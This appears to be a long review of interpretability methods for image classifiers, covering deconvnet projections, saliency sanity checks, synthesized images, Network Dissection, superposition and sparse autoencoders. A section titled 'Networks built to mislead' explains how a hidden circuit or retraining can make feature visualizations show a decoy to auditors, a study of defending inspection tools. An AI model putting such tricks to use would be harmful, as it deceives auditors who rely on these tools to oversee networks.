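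They also found that a bug in the earlier paper's code for guided backpropagation had kept the published pictures identical even after the early layers were randomized. The correct conclusion is only that the pictures don't depend on the weights of later layers. This agrees with Nie and colleagues, who found that randomizing only VGG-16's first layer blurred the picture, while randomizing only a late convolutional layer left it clean.

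Sixt and colleagues measured the loss of information directly. They replaced the backward signal in a high layer with one set of random numbers, then with another, and compared the two results lower down. If both results point in the same direction, the picture can't depend on the signal from the high layer. For example, suppose each layer multiplies the signal by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) start with a cosine similarity of 0. After one layer they become (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a similarity of 0.8. After three layers they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a similarity of 0.997.

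They prove that long products of matrices without negative entries generally behave this way. The proof covers some popular methods that pass down only positive contributions. It doesn't cover the deconvnet, because its kernels have negative weights and its rectifier makes the backward pass nonlinear. For the deconvnet, they refer to the image-recovery argument.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory that doesn't require non-negative matrices and also covers guided backpropagation. It cites earlier evidence that many of these methods are insensitive to changes in the weights but do well in tests that block out parts of the image. The gray-square experiment is a test of this kind, so the deconvnet could pass it and still fail the randomization test. The paper also compared how closely pictures match the input when they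 start from VGG-16's strongest and weakest activations. The two groups differed notably in the bottom layers, which again suggests the starting point matters more there.

### A defense of guided backpropagation

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the randomization test can reject a good method. If an image contains only a digit, the saliency map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map for a random network might too. The two maps would then look similar because the image is simple, not because the method is faulty. ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centered object, could have the same effect.

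They therefore designed tasks in which the correct picture should look different from a random network's. In one, each image combined two small ImageNet photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a certain group of categories determined the label. A ResNet-18 trained on this task was about 77% accurate. For this network, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso alone. For a random network and one trained on ordinary ImageNet, they highlighted both photographs. Tasks with digits gave similar results. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

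Sixt and colleagues use the same fact about ImageNet in the opposite way. Because each photograph has only one object, a method that ignores the chosen category still highlights it, so the failure goes unnoticed.

The two positions are compatible. Guided backpropagation depends on the trained network, because the convolutional layers filter out patches that don't matter for the task. After training on the paired images, those layers may filter out the baboon. But Yona and Greenfeld compare different networks, not different units in one network, so their results don't refute the objection that the choice of unit hardly matters. They also didn't test the deconvnet, and they judged the pictures by eye.

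### Can people predict a unit's response from synthesized images?

Synthesized images largely replaced the deconvnet, and they avoid its main problem. The search for an image usually starts from noise, so no photograph supplies the switches and masks, which, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, change with the image. Feeding the finished image back into the network can also confirm that the unit responds strongly to it. But a strong response to a strange synthetic pattern may not show much about how the unit responds to photographs.

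Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants saw reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated it. They were right 82% of the time with synthesized reference images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. With only a single reference image, they were right 65% of the time if it was synthesized and 73% if it was a photograph. Both experts and lay people did better with photographs.

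Synthesized images are clearly informative, but less so than simply collecting the photographs that activate a unit most. The task somewhat favors photographs, since the two new images are photographs too. It also uses photographs that produce extreme responses, so a rough idea of the unit's preference is often enough to choose correctly.

In a second study from 2021, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and colleagues used a harder task that resembles the gray-square experiment. Participants saw a photograph with a square covering one of two places and had to judge which square changed the unit's activation more. The study included a large online experiment and tests with experts. Without any reference images, participants were right 60% of the time, presumably because the square covering the main object is a good guess. Synthesized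 images raised this to 68%, and other kinds of reference images, including photographs, raised it to 66% or 67%. None of these images gave people a precise idea of which part of a photograph activates a unit.

Newer networks are no easier to interpret in this way. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel collected more than 120,000 responses from participants about 767 units in nine networks. No network did better than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets helped. A follow-up in 2024 replaced the participants with an automated score and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Units in more accurate networks tended to be harder to interpret.

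### Networks built to mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) showed that a synthesized image can be entirely unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. The researchers added a small circuit to a network that distinguishes photographs from synthesized images and makes the unit behave differently for each. In simplified form, the unit's output is

u = max(0, a − Ks) + max(0, d − K(1 − s)),

where a is the unit's ordinary response, d is the response to a decoy pattern, s is 0 for photographs and 1 for synthesized images, and K is a large number. With a = 5, d = 2 and K = 100, the output is 5 for a photograph and 2 for a synthesized image. The search for the best image starts from noise, where s is 1, so it increases d and ends up drawing the decoy. On photographs, the unit works exactly as before.

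Such a circuit is unlikely to form by accident, but the paper also reports that ordinary, unmodified networks process synthesized images very differently from photographs. A synthesized image may therefore excite a unit through a path in the network that photographs rarely activate.

The paper also proves that synthesized images are reliable only for a very small class of functions. A first-layer unit before the rectifier is a favorable case because the image that excites it most reveals its kernel, which determines how its responses to any two images differ. Without a restriction on the functions units can compute, two units can be most excited by the same image but respond differently to every photograph.

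An attacker can also manipulate the pictures without adding a circuit. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues retrained existing networks so that the search ends at an image they chose, with little loss of accuracy. The search begins with images unlike any photograph, and they changed how the unit responds to such images. They also propose a defense. This kind of manipulation matters most to an auditor inspecting a network supplied by someone else.

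### What to use each picture for

Top-activating photographs are the best starting point for most units, because they are real inputs that strongly activate the unit and they helped people most in the first prediction task. They don't show which part of the photograph matters. A deconvnet projection can suggest which part does in the lower layers, where the picture still clearly depends on the chosen unit. In the upper layers, it is safer to treat the projection as an outline drawing of part of the photograph, and to find the important part by covering or editing areas of the photograph and measuring the unit's response. The gradient is noisier, but it is exact for very small changes to the pixels and depends more on the chosen category than the other two projections do.

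A synthesized image proves that a pattern can excite the unit, if one has checked the unit's response to it. The image can also suggest that the unit responds to a texture or shape that appears on only one kind of object in the photographs. Checking this requires testing the unit on photographs that have the pattern without the object, and on others that have the object without the pattern.

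## Does one unit stand for one feature?

Printed kernels, top-nine displays and deconvnet projections all describe a network one unit at a time. But a layer's activity is a list of numbers, and one could just as well study weighted combinations of them. A month after the deconvnet paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) argued that single units in high layers are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Its seven authors included Rob Fergus; Dumitru Erhan, who had introduced activation maximization; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper.

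### Single units and random directions

Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for image x. To find the images that excite unit i most, one looks for

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the product picks out that unit's activation. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a list v of random weights,

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩,

which ranks the images by a random mixture of all the units. Such a list is called a direction in the layer's activation space. In both cases, they searched only images that the network had not trained on.

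They ran the comparison on a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and on AlexNet, using its validation photographs. For single units in the digit network, the top images shared features such as a diagonal stroke or a round lower stroke. The top images for random directions also had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the layer as a whole carries the meaning, and that its units are not a better set of directions to inspect than a random set. (The same paper introduced adversarial examples, images with hardly perceptible changes that make a network misclassify them.)

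The evidence is a few rows of pictures judged by eye, and the paper doesn't specify which AlexNet layer they come from. More fundamentally, the top images are a tiny and unusual sample. Suppose one unit responds to dog faces and another to wheels, and each usually outputs 0 but can reach 10. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the best dog photograph scores 6 and the best wheel photograph scores 8. If there are enough good wheel photographs, the top nine images will all show wheels, although the direction also responds strongly to dogs. A coherent row therefore doesn't prove that a direction, or a single unit, responds to only one feature.

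### Scoring units by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgment by eye with a measurement over a whole dataset. They built the dataset by combining several image collections, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colors, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels.

For each unit, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. They enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the image and mark the region above that level. The score for a concept is the intersection over union,

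IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region),

with both counts added up over all relevant images. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, "dog" covers 800 and 300 are in both, the score is 300/1,500, or 0.2. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

This threshold is low, since the two regions need to share only about 8% of their area when they are the same size. According to Bau and colleagues, other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The score also disadvantages common concepts. A color that covers a fifth of all pixels can't score above about 0.025, because the unit marks only about 0.5% of all pixels.

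They also asked people to judge the units of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs. One group had described each unit from its top image patches, and a unit counted as interpretable if other people confirmed the description. The breakdown by type comes from a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). The last column gives the percentage of interpretable units for which people accepted the automatic label.

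| Layer | Interpretable units | Colors, textures, materials | Parts, objects, scenes | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 100 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 110 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 100 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 43 | 151 | 71% |

The shift from colors and textures to objects matches the progression that Zeiler and Fergus described. The labeling program gives a low score to a unit that detects something the dataset has no label for. People and the program sometimes described the same unit differently. For example, people labeled one unit in layer 4 "windows", while the program labeled it "chequered".

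### Rotating the layer

To test the claim about random directions, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the 256 activations in layer 5 of the scene-trained AlexNet. Each new coordinate is a weighted mixture of all 256 units. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it by multiplying by Qᵀ. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original, but it should have matched about as many if any direction were as good as a unit. Partial rotations caused smaller losses.

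Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Places365, another scene collection. The number of matched concepts dropped in both. To check that a network can learn from rotated activity, they also retrained the layers above it on Places365. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it, so interpretable units are not necessary for accuracy.

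Zhou and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for the earlier result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top patches for a rotated direction looked as consistent as those for a unit, but the direction overlapped less with the concept across the dataset. We would expect this if the top images don't show a direction's other responses, as in the example with dogs and wheels.

The rotation experiment is much stronger evidence than the rows of pictures, at least for layer 5. It doesn't directly refute Szegedy and colleagues on AlexNet's fully connected layers, because those layers have no feature maps to compare with labeled regions. It also doesn't show that each unit detects only one thing. Network Dissection keeps only a unit's best label, so a unit that detects dogs and also responds to wheels still counts as a dog detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural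 Network*, a 2020 follow-up to *Network Dissection*, also switches units on and off to test what they contribute to the network's behavior.

### Units with several meanings

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The unit Girshick and colleagues found in AlexNet's fifth layer, which responds to dog faces and arrays of dots, may be an example, though dark dots could count as its single feature. Zhou and colleagues faced a similar choice with a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and they classed the two as one broader concept.

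Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study one explanation for polysemantic units. If a network can use more features than it has units, it may store them as overlapping directions. This is called superposition. They demonstrated it in a small network that compresses a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and tries to recover the list as

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

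Each column of W is the direction assigned to one feature.

With three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. For example, the features could have these directions:

- dog faces: (0.87, 0.5)
- wheels: (−0.87, 0.5)
- text: (0, −1)

Let the bias b be zero. If an image contains only a dog face, then h = (0.87, 0.5). The dot products of h with the three directions are (1, −0.5, −0.5), which the rectifier turns into the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). If the image contains a dog face and a wheel, then h = (0, 1) and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the network recovers both features at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and the network recovers nothing.

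Superposition therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. If each of the three appears independently in 5% of images, two or more appear together in only about 0.7% of images. If each appears in half the images, two or more appear together in half of them.

Each feature has a clear direction in h, which combines both units. But the second unit is 0.5 for both a dog face and a wheel, so anyone who studied only that unit would see a mixture of dogs and wheels in its top images and might conclude that it makes no sense.

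Networks learned such arrangements in training. A network with two dimensions and five features of different importance kept only the two most important features when all five occurred often. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model with equally important features and also finds an intermediate range, in which the stored features overlap but the network still drops some features.

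### Why features sometimes line up with units

Superposition alone would not explain the rotation result, because it doesn't make features favor single units over other directions. Elhage and colleagues propose a second influence, which they call a privileged basis. The rectifier acts on each unit separately, so rotating a layer before the rectifier would change what the network computes. This encourages features to align with units during training. How well they align depends on whether superposition or the privileged basis has the stronger influence.

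Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network of 40 rectified units that had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every unit served a single feature. At 10%, a few units served more than one, and at 0.1% all of them did. Between 10% and 0.1%, many units had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all the patches that most strongly activated such a unit would contain its main feature, so a display of the top nine could make the unit appear to respond to only that feature.

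An earlier result from *Network Dissection* fits this account. When Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and widened layer 5 from 256 to 768 units, many more distinct concept detectors appeared, although accuracy stayed about the same. That could be because fewer features had to share a unit. However, widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of distinct detectors further. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that separating more would not help with its task.

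The toy models show that superposition can happen, but they don't measure how much of it occurs in an image classifier. Elhage and colleagues think real networks probably tend toward superposition too, but they are much less sure that the neat geometric arrangements carry over. They also find "feature" hard to define. They prefer to define it as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit to, though they admit this is slightly circular.

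### The missing curve detectors

If features are directions, one can try to find them after training. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature. Training uses the same two penalties as Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, one on the error and one on using many features at once, but applies them to activations instead of pixels. A single trained layer, the encoder, computes the strengths, so no search is needed for each image. The dictionary of directions is usually several times larger than the number of units.

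In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. InceptionV1 was a good test case because earlier researchers had cataloged its units one by one. Its curve detectors, which each respond to curves at a certain orientation, were among the best understood, but the known ones didn't cover every orientation.

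Gorton measured responses to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched known curve units. Others responded to curves at several of the orientations that no individual unit had responded to, so inspecting units one by one could not have found these detectors.

The autoencoders also split up units that had seemed confusing. One second-layer unit, which the earlier researchers could not categorize, contributed to features for brightness gradients at several angles, for color contrast and for more complex Gabor-like patterns. Another unit, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. The double-curve feature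 became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but also shows that the features found depend on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses.

A curve's orientation varies continuously, so the new curve detectors might come from a larger dictionary dividing the same range into finer steps. If so, the joint activity of neighboring units already represented the missing orientations, and there is no single correct number of curve detectors. Other researchers have argued for studying whole surfaces of related activations instead of single directions.

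Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, without a systematic test of how typical they are. The study examined images from ten activation levels, from near zero to the maximum, to avoid being misled by the strongest responses. In the layer with the curve detectors, the main autoencoder covered only one of the four branches. In a later autoencoder trained on all four, no feature lay entirely in that branch, and the most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, which agrees with the grouping that Voss and colleagues reported, but many other features were spread across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers.

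### Newer vision models and criticism

Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to larger vision models, with mixed results. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) concludes that the features are interpretable and useful in image encoders, models that combine images with text, and image generators. Its tests included recognizing unfamiliar kinds of images and steering what a generator draws.

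*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that most researchers still explain a feature by showing the images that activate it most. This works for features that correspond to a particular place in the image but may fail for others, so interpreting the images remains a problem even with better directions.

Two studies from 2026 test whether the features match concepts that people recognize. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) matches features to labels, as Network Dissection does for units, but allows a group of features to represent one concept. For instance, a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies could together represent "striped belly". The study then tests the match on pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes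 from plain to striped. The matched features should switch on when the stripes appear.

Klotz and colleagues also ran the evaluations on untrained autoencoders with random weights. Only their own two scores reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, so a good score on the other measures they tested is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changed attribute. The team recommends dictionaries of moderate size.

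*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a description of a feature predicts its activity. One language model writes captions for patches of images. A second receives the captions and the feature's activations for five strongly activating images, and proposes a description of what the feature responds to. A model then uses that description to predict the activations for ten other images, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

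A user study supported this score, but the score did not correlate with the usual measures of interpretability, such as how sparse the features are or how little their directions overlap. Those measures did not correlate with one another either. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind can verify that the features are interpretable. They add that an autoencoder can satisfy all the mathematical conditions of superposition without finding anything that makes sense to people.

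An autoencoder's features need the same testing on edited images as single units do, but these criticisms don't show that single units are the right thing to study after all.

### Why first-layer kernels are readable

In the first layer, one can compare units with random directions without looking at any photographs. Before the rectifier and apart from the biases, φ(x) = Wx, where each row of W is a kernel. A random direction then gives

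⟨Wx, v⟩ = (Wᵀv) · x,

so it is also a kernel, namely a weighted sum of all 96. Printed as a tile, it would generally show stripes at many angles mixed with patches of color. The trained kernels are mostly clean stripes or blobs, so the first layer's units clearly differ from random directions.

A first-layer unit's kernel and bias determine its response to every patch, so any second pattern it preferred would also have to appear in the tile showing its kernel. In deeper layers, a unit can also respond to a second feature that doesn't appear in any of the nine patches that activate it most strongly.

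First-layer features are also common. Far more photographs contain edges at every angle than contain a floppy ear. Elhage and colleagues report that the proportion of polysemantic units in InceptionV1 rises with depth, and suggest this is because higher-level features are rarer and therefore easier to store in superposition. A patch 11 pixels wide can also hold fewer kinds of things than one 163 pixels wide. The first layer is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the network. *ESSI* (2026), a paper on searching for autoencoder features, calls the Gabor filters in Inception's early layers a lucky exception.

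Even in the first layer, units can be readable without each having its own feature. Only 59% of the first-layer units in the scene-trained AlexNet counted as interpretable, fewer than in the fifth layer, partly because people saw image patches instead of the kernels, and it is easier to agree on "dog" than on a description of a texture. Gorton's examples include a first-layer feature that was clearer than the unit closest to it. A striped kernel also responds to a range of angles. An edge at 20 degrees can excite kernels tuned to 10 and 30 degrees, and only their combined responses show its angle.

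## How did this work lead to later interpretability research?

Displaying the weights as images works only for the first layer, so studying deeper units required another kind of picture. By the end of 2013, two methods worked on ImageNet networks. One projects activity back onto a photograph, as the deconvnet does, and the other synthesizes an image by activation maximization. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which appeared a month after the deconvnet paper, used both. Later work drew mostly on synthesis, as its reference lists, software and acknowledgments show.

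### From projection to attribution

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman entered their saliency maps in the 2013 ImageNet localization task, in which a program has to draw a box around the object it names. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colors and the least salient 30% as samples of the background. A segmentation program used these samples to separate the object from the background, and they drew the box around the largest connected object region. The top-5 error was 46.4%, much higher than the winner's 29.9%. But their network had learned only from category labels, and it still beat their fully supervised 2012 entry, which had an error of 50.0%.

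Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM followed this work. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) presents software that includes the deconvnet, the gradient, guided backpropagation and a gray-square test with an adjustable square size.

These methods are now usually called attribution. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, define attribution as the study of which part of an example is responsible for a network's activity. They use "feature visualization" to mean generating examples of what a network, or part of it, responds to. Zeiler and Fergus had used the phrase differently, as the heading for their projections.

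### Synthesizing an image for a category

Erhan and colleagues had kept the strength of the synthesized image fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* uses a penalty instead and looks for

arg max S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S(I) is the score of a category for the image I, and λ sets how much a strong image costs. For a first-layer unit before the rectifier, S(I) is w · I plus a constant. The gradient of the whole expression is then w − 2λI, which is zero at I = w/(2λ). The solution is the printed kernel again, and λ affects only its contrast.

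The score is the network's output before it becomes a probability. If the scores for "dog" and "cat" are 2 and 0 and there are no other categories, "dog" has a probability of 88%. Lowering the cat score to −2 raises this to 98% without making the image any more doglike. Simonyan and colleagues got less distinct pictures when they maximized the probability instead of the score. *Feature Visualization* suggests another possible reason for this, that the formula that turns scores into probabilities may make the search harder.

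Labels made the method easier to use than it had been for Le's group, because each category in a classifier has a known output unit. That group had trained its network without labels, so it first needed annotated images to find the unit for cats.

### Why the search needs regularization

Without further restrictions, the search produces images that activate the unit strongly but look like noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes extreme pixel values, fine regular patterns, and repeated motifs with no overall structure in these images. Regularization adds restrictions that steer the search away from them.

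Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the fine patterns, which they trace to the first layer. They averaged the responses of edge filters in AlexNet-style networks over the ImageNet validation photographs. The average response was 90 for the five filters with the lowest frequencies and 5.4 for the five with the highest, presumably because photographs contain much less fine detail than coarse structure. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds equally therefore needs weights about 17 times as large for the high-frequency filters. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it changes the image's fine detail much more than its coarse structure.

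*Feature Visualization* points to strides and pooling, which create a regular pattern in the gradient. In AlexNet's first layer, for example, the kernels are 11 pixels wide and have a stride of 4, so three of every four pixels in a row lie under three kernel positions and the fourth lies under only two. In two dimensions, a pixel can belong to nine, six or four patches, and the pattern repeats every 4 pixels. In the Zeiler-Fergus network, the numbers are 16, 12 and 9, so the contrast is somewhat weaker. Both causes can operate at once, and neither source measures how much each contributes.

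Yosinski and colleagues regularize by altering the image after every step:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x).

Here a is the unit's activation, η is the step size, and r is a small correction. They tried four corrections:

- shrinking all pixel values slightly
- blurring the image
- setting the weakest pixels to zero
- setting to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation, estimated as the pixel times its gradient

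"Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization" (2015) tested 300 random combinations of settings for generating images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, and picked four that complement one another. The combination it considered best only shrinks the pixel values slightly and blurs the image every fourth step. Another setting removes pixels that contribute little to the neuron's activation. Estimating those contributions is a form of attribution, so feature visualization and attribution overlap here.

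### A toolbox with both methods

The same paper introduced a program that runs a near copy of AlexNet on live webcam video. For a selected unit, the program shows the feature map, its deconvnet projection, the nine training patches that activate the unit most, the projections of those patches, and nine synthesized images.

One unit in the fifth layer responded to human faces, a cat's face and a lion's face, although ImageNet has no category for faces. Another seemed to be a dog-face detector, and all nine of its top patches were consistent with this. On the live image, it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. The synthesized images partly showed the response to flowers, but the top patches and their projections did not show it at all.

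### DeepDream

In June 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka described similar experiments in a Google blog post titled *Inceptionism*. The dumbbells they synthesized had muscular arms attached, apparently because the training photographs seldom showed a dumbbell without an arm. They also started from ordinary photographs and strengthened whatever a layer had detected in them, which filled pictures of clouds with animals. Google released the code as DeepDream.

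*Feature Visualization* gives the DeepDream objective as the sum of the squares of a layer's activations. Its gradient is

2 Σ aᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x,

so a unit with an activation of 5 counts five times as much as an equally sensitive unit with an activation of 1. Faint resemblances grow stronger with every step.

DeepDream's gradient is closely related to the deconvnet, since both backward passes start with activation values. If the deconvnet starts with all the activations of a layer and uses the gradient's rule at each rectifier, it produces half the DeepDream gradient, apart from contrast normalization. DeepDream synthesizes a new image by adding this projection to the photograph and repeating the process.

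### What *Feature Visualization* added

The 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert is mainly about better regularization. It places the options on a scale from an unrestricted search for images that excite a unit, which finds noise, to a search limited to photographs in a dataset, where one can't tell what excites the unit from what merely appears alongside it. Using networks trained to generate realistic images is close to the dataset end of the scale. This gives the most photographic results, but it may be unclear whether a detail comes from the unit or from the generator.

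The article's own images rely on two techniques. The first randomly shifts, rescales and rotates the image slightly before each step. A one-pixel shift can change a unit's response to stripes with a period of 2 pixels from +1 to −1, but it only lowers the response to stripes with a period of 40 pixels to 0.99. Fine patterns therefore cancel out over many steps, and larger shapes remain.

A second way to get natural-looking pictures is to search over the strengths of waves instead of over pixels. Each wave's strength is measured relative to its usual strength in photographs. The same gradient in the image then moves a wave in proportion to the square of that usual strength, so a coarse wave typically 10 times as strong as a fine one moves 100 times as far. The images that maximize the activation stay the same, but the search takes a different route and may end at a different image. Olah and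 colleagues aren't sure whether the change only speeds up the search or also restricts it. Either way, part of the pictures' natural look comes from the researchers' knowledge of photographs, not from the unit.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) synthesized several images at once for the same unit and rewarded differences between them. For one unit, a single image suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that it responded to fur instead. Photographs that strongly activated the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a color and texture similar to fur. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had addressed the same problem by starting the search from different photographs.

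### What the reference lists show

The table shows which of the early papers each later work cites. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combines synthesized images with attribution in interactive displays. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Circuits series, which also includes *Branch Specialization*.

| | Erhan (2009) | AlexNet (2012) | Deconvnet (2013–14) | Class images (2013) |
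|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues, 2015 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Feature Visualization*, 2017 | yes | no | no | yes |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, 2018 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *Zoom In*, 2020 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Branch Specialization*, 2021 | yes | yes | no | yes |

Erhan's report and the class images appear in all five lists. The deconvnet is missing from two, including the one in the article that set out the methods for the rest. Where it appears, it seems to have a minor role. The 2018 article lists it next to guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, presumably as an attribution method. In *Zoom In*, it is in what looks like a group of about a dozen visualization examples.

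People and software also connect the early work to later interpretability research. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in the blog post announcing their article, write that they "continued the original line of research behind DeepDream". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also wrote most of Lucid, the software library used for these articles. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues say that all their work on InceptionV1 is indebted to Mordvintsev. Erhan co-authored the paper that introduced InceptionV1.

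The deconvnet paper helped make the top-nine display and the idea of a hierarchy from edges to objects familiar across the field, an influence that can't be seen in reference lists. But the Circuits researchers did not build on its method.

One good technical reason to prefer synthesis was that its images tended to be more specific to individual units. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues fed each synthesized image back into their network, recorded the responses of the other units, and found that most images mainly excited the unit they were made for. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that deconvnet pictures of different high-layer units can look almost the same if they come from the same photograph.

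### Reading the weights between units

The Circuits articles, published from 2020 to 2021, made the weights of deeper layers interpretable by first working out what each unit responds to. Each weight could then be understood as a connection between two units with known meanings.

Olah and colleagues make three claims, which they call speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in a layer's activation space.
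2. Weights connect features into circuits, which one can also study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and tasks.

Their main example for the second claim is a curve detector in InceptionV1. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects it to an earlier, cruder detector for curves at the same angle. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the later detector responds when short curved pieces line up to form a longer curve. The weights from earlier detectors for the opposite angle are negative. (The grid is a simplification, because the network connects the detectors in two steps and the calculation ignores the rectifier between them.) To test their understanding, the researchers set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

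The circuits also provide evidence on whether networks respond to the arrangement of parts, which the deconvnet pictures couldn't settle. One unit for cars has positive weights for windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. Units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. Arrangement clearly affects these units, but the examples don't show how much the final label depends on it.

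In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of giving it a separate unit. This is the article's example of superposition. Units with several meanings are a serious obstacle to this kind of reading because, if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Some researchers did not find pictures of units convincing as scientific evidence. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a 2020 critique, cites Erhan, the deconvnet paper and Olah's articles in a broad list of interpretability work, and objects that many such methods rely on intuition built from individual examples. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues answer a similar worry by arguing that claims about circuits can be proved wrong, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what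 happens when its weights change. They concede that such claims cover much less than the behavior of a whole network.

### First-layer filters as an argument

*Zoom In* uses AlexNet's kernels as the starting point for its third claim, that features recur across networks. Researchers already accept that networks trained on photographs learn Gabor filters in the first layer. Olah and colleagues ask why meaningful features in later layers, if they exist, shouldn't recur too. *Curve Detectors*, another article in the series, describes curve detectors as a modest step from first-layer edge detectors.

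The analogy between first-layer filters and deeper features is weaker than it seems. The best explanations for first-layer filters depend on the statistics of small image patches and hardly at all on the labels. There is no comparable explanation for a dog-head detector, which depends much more on the categories in the dataset. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a ResNet. They call this direct evidence anecdotal, and it supports the claim that different networks learn similar features only for early layers, where the analogy is also strongest.

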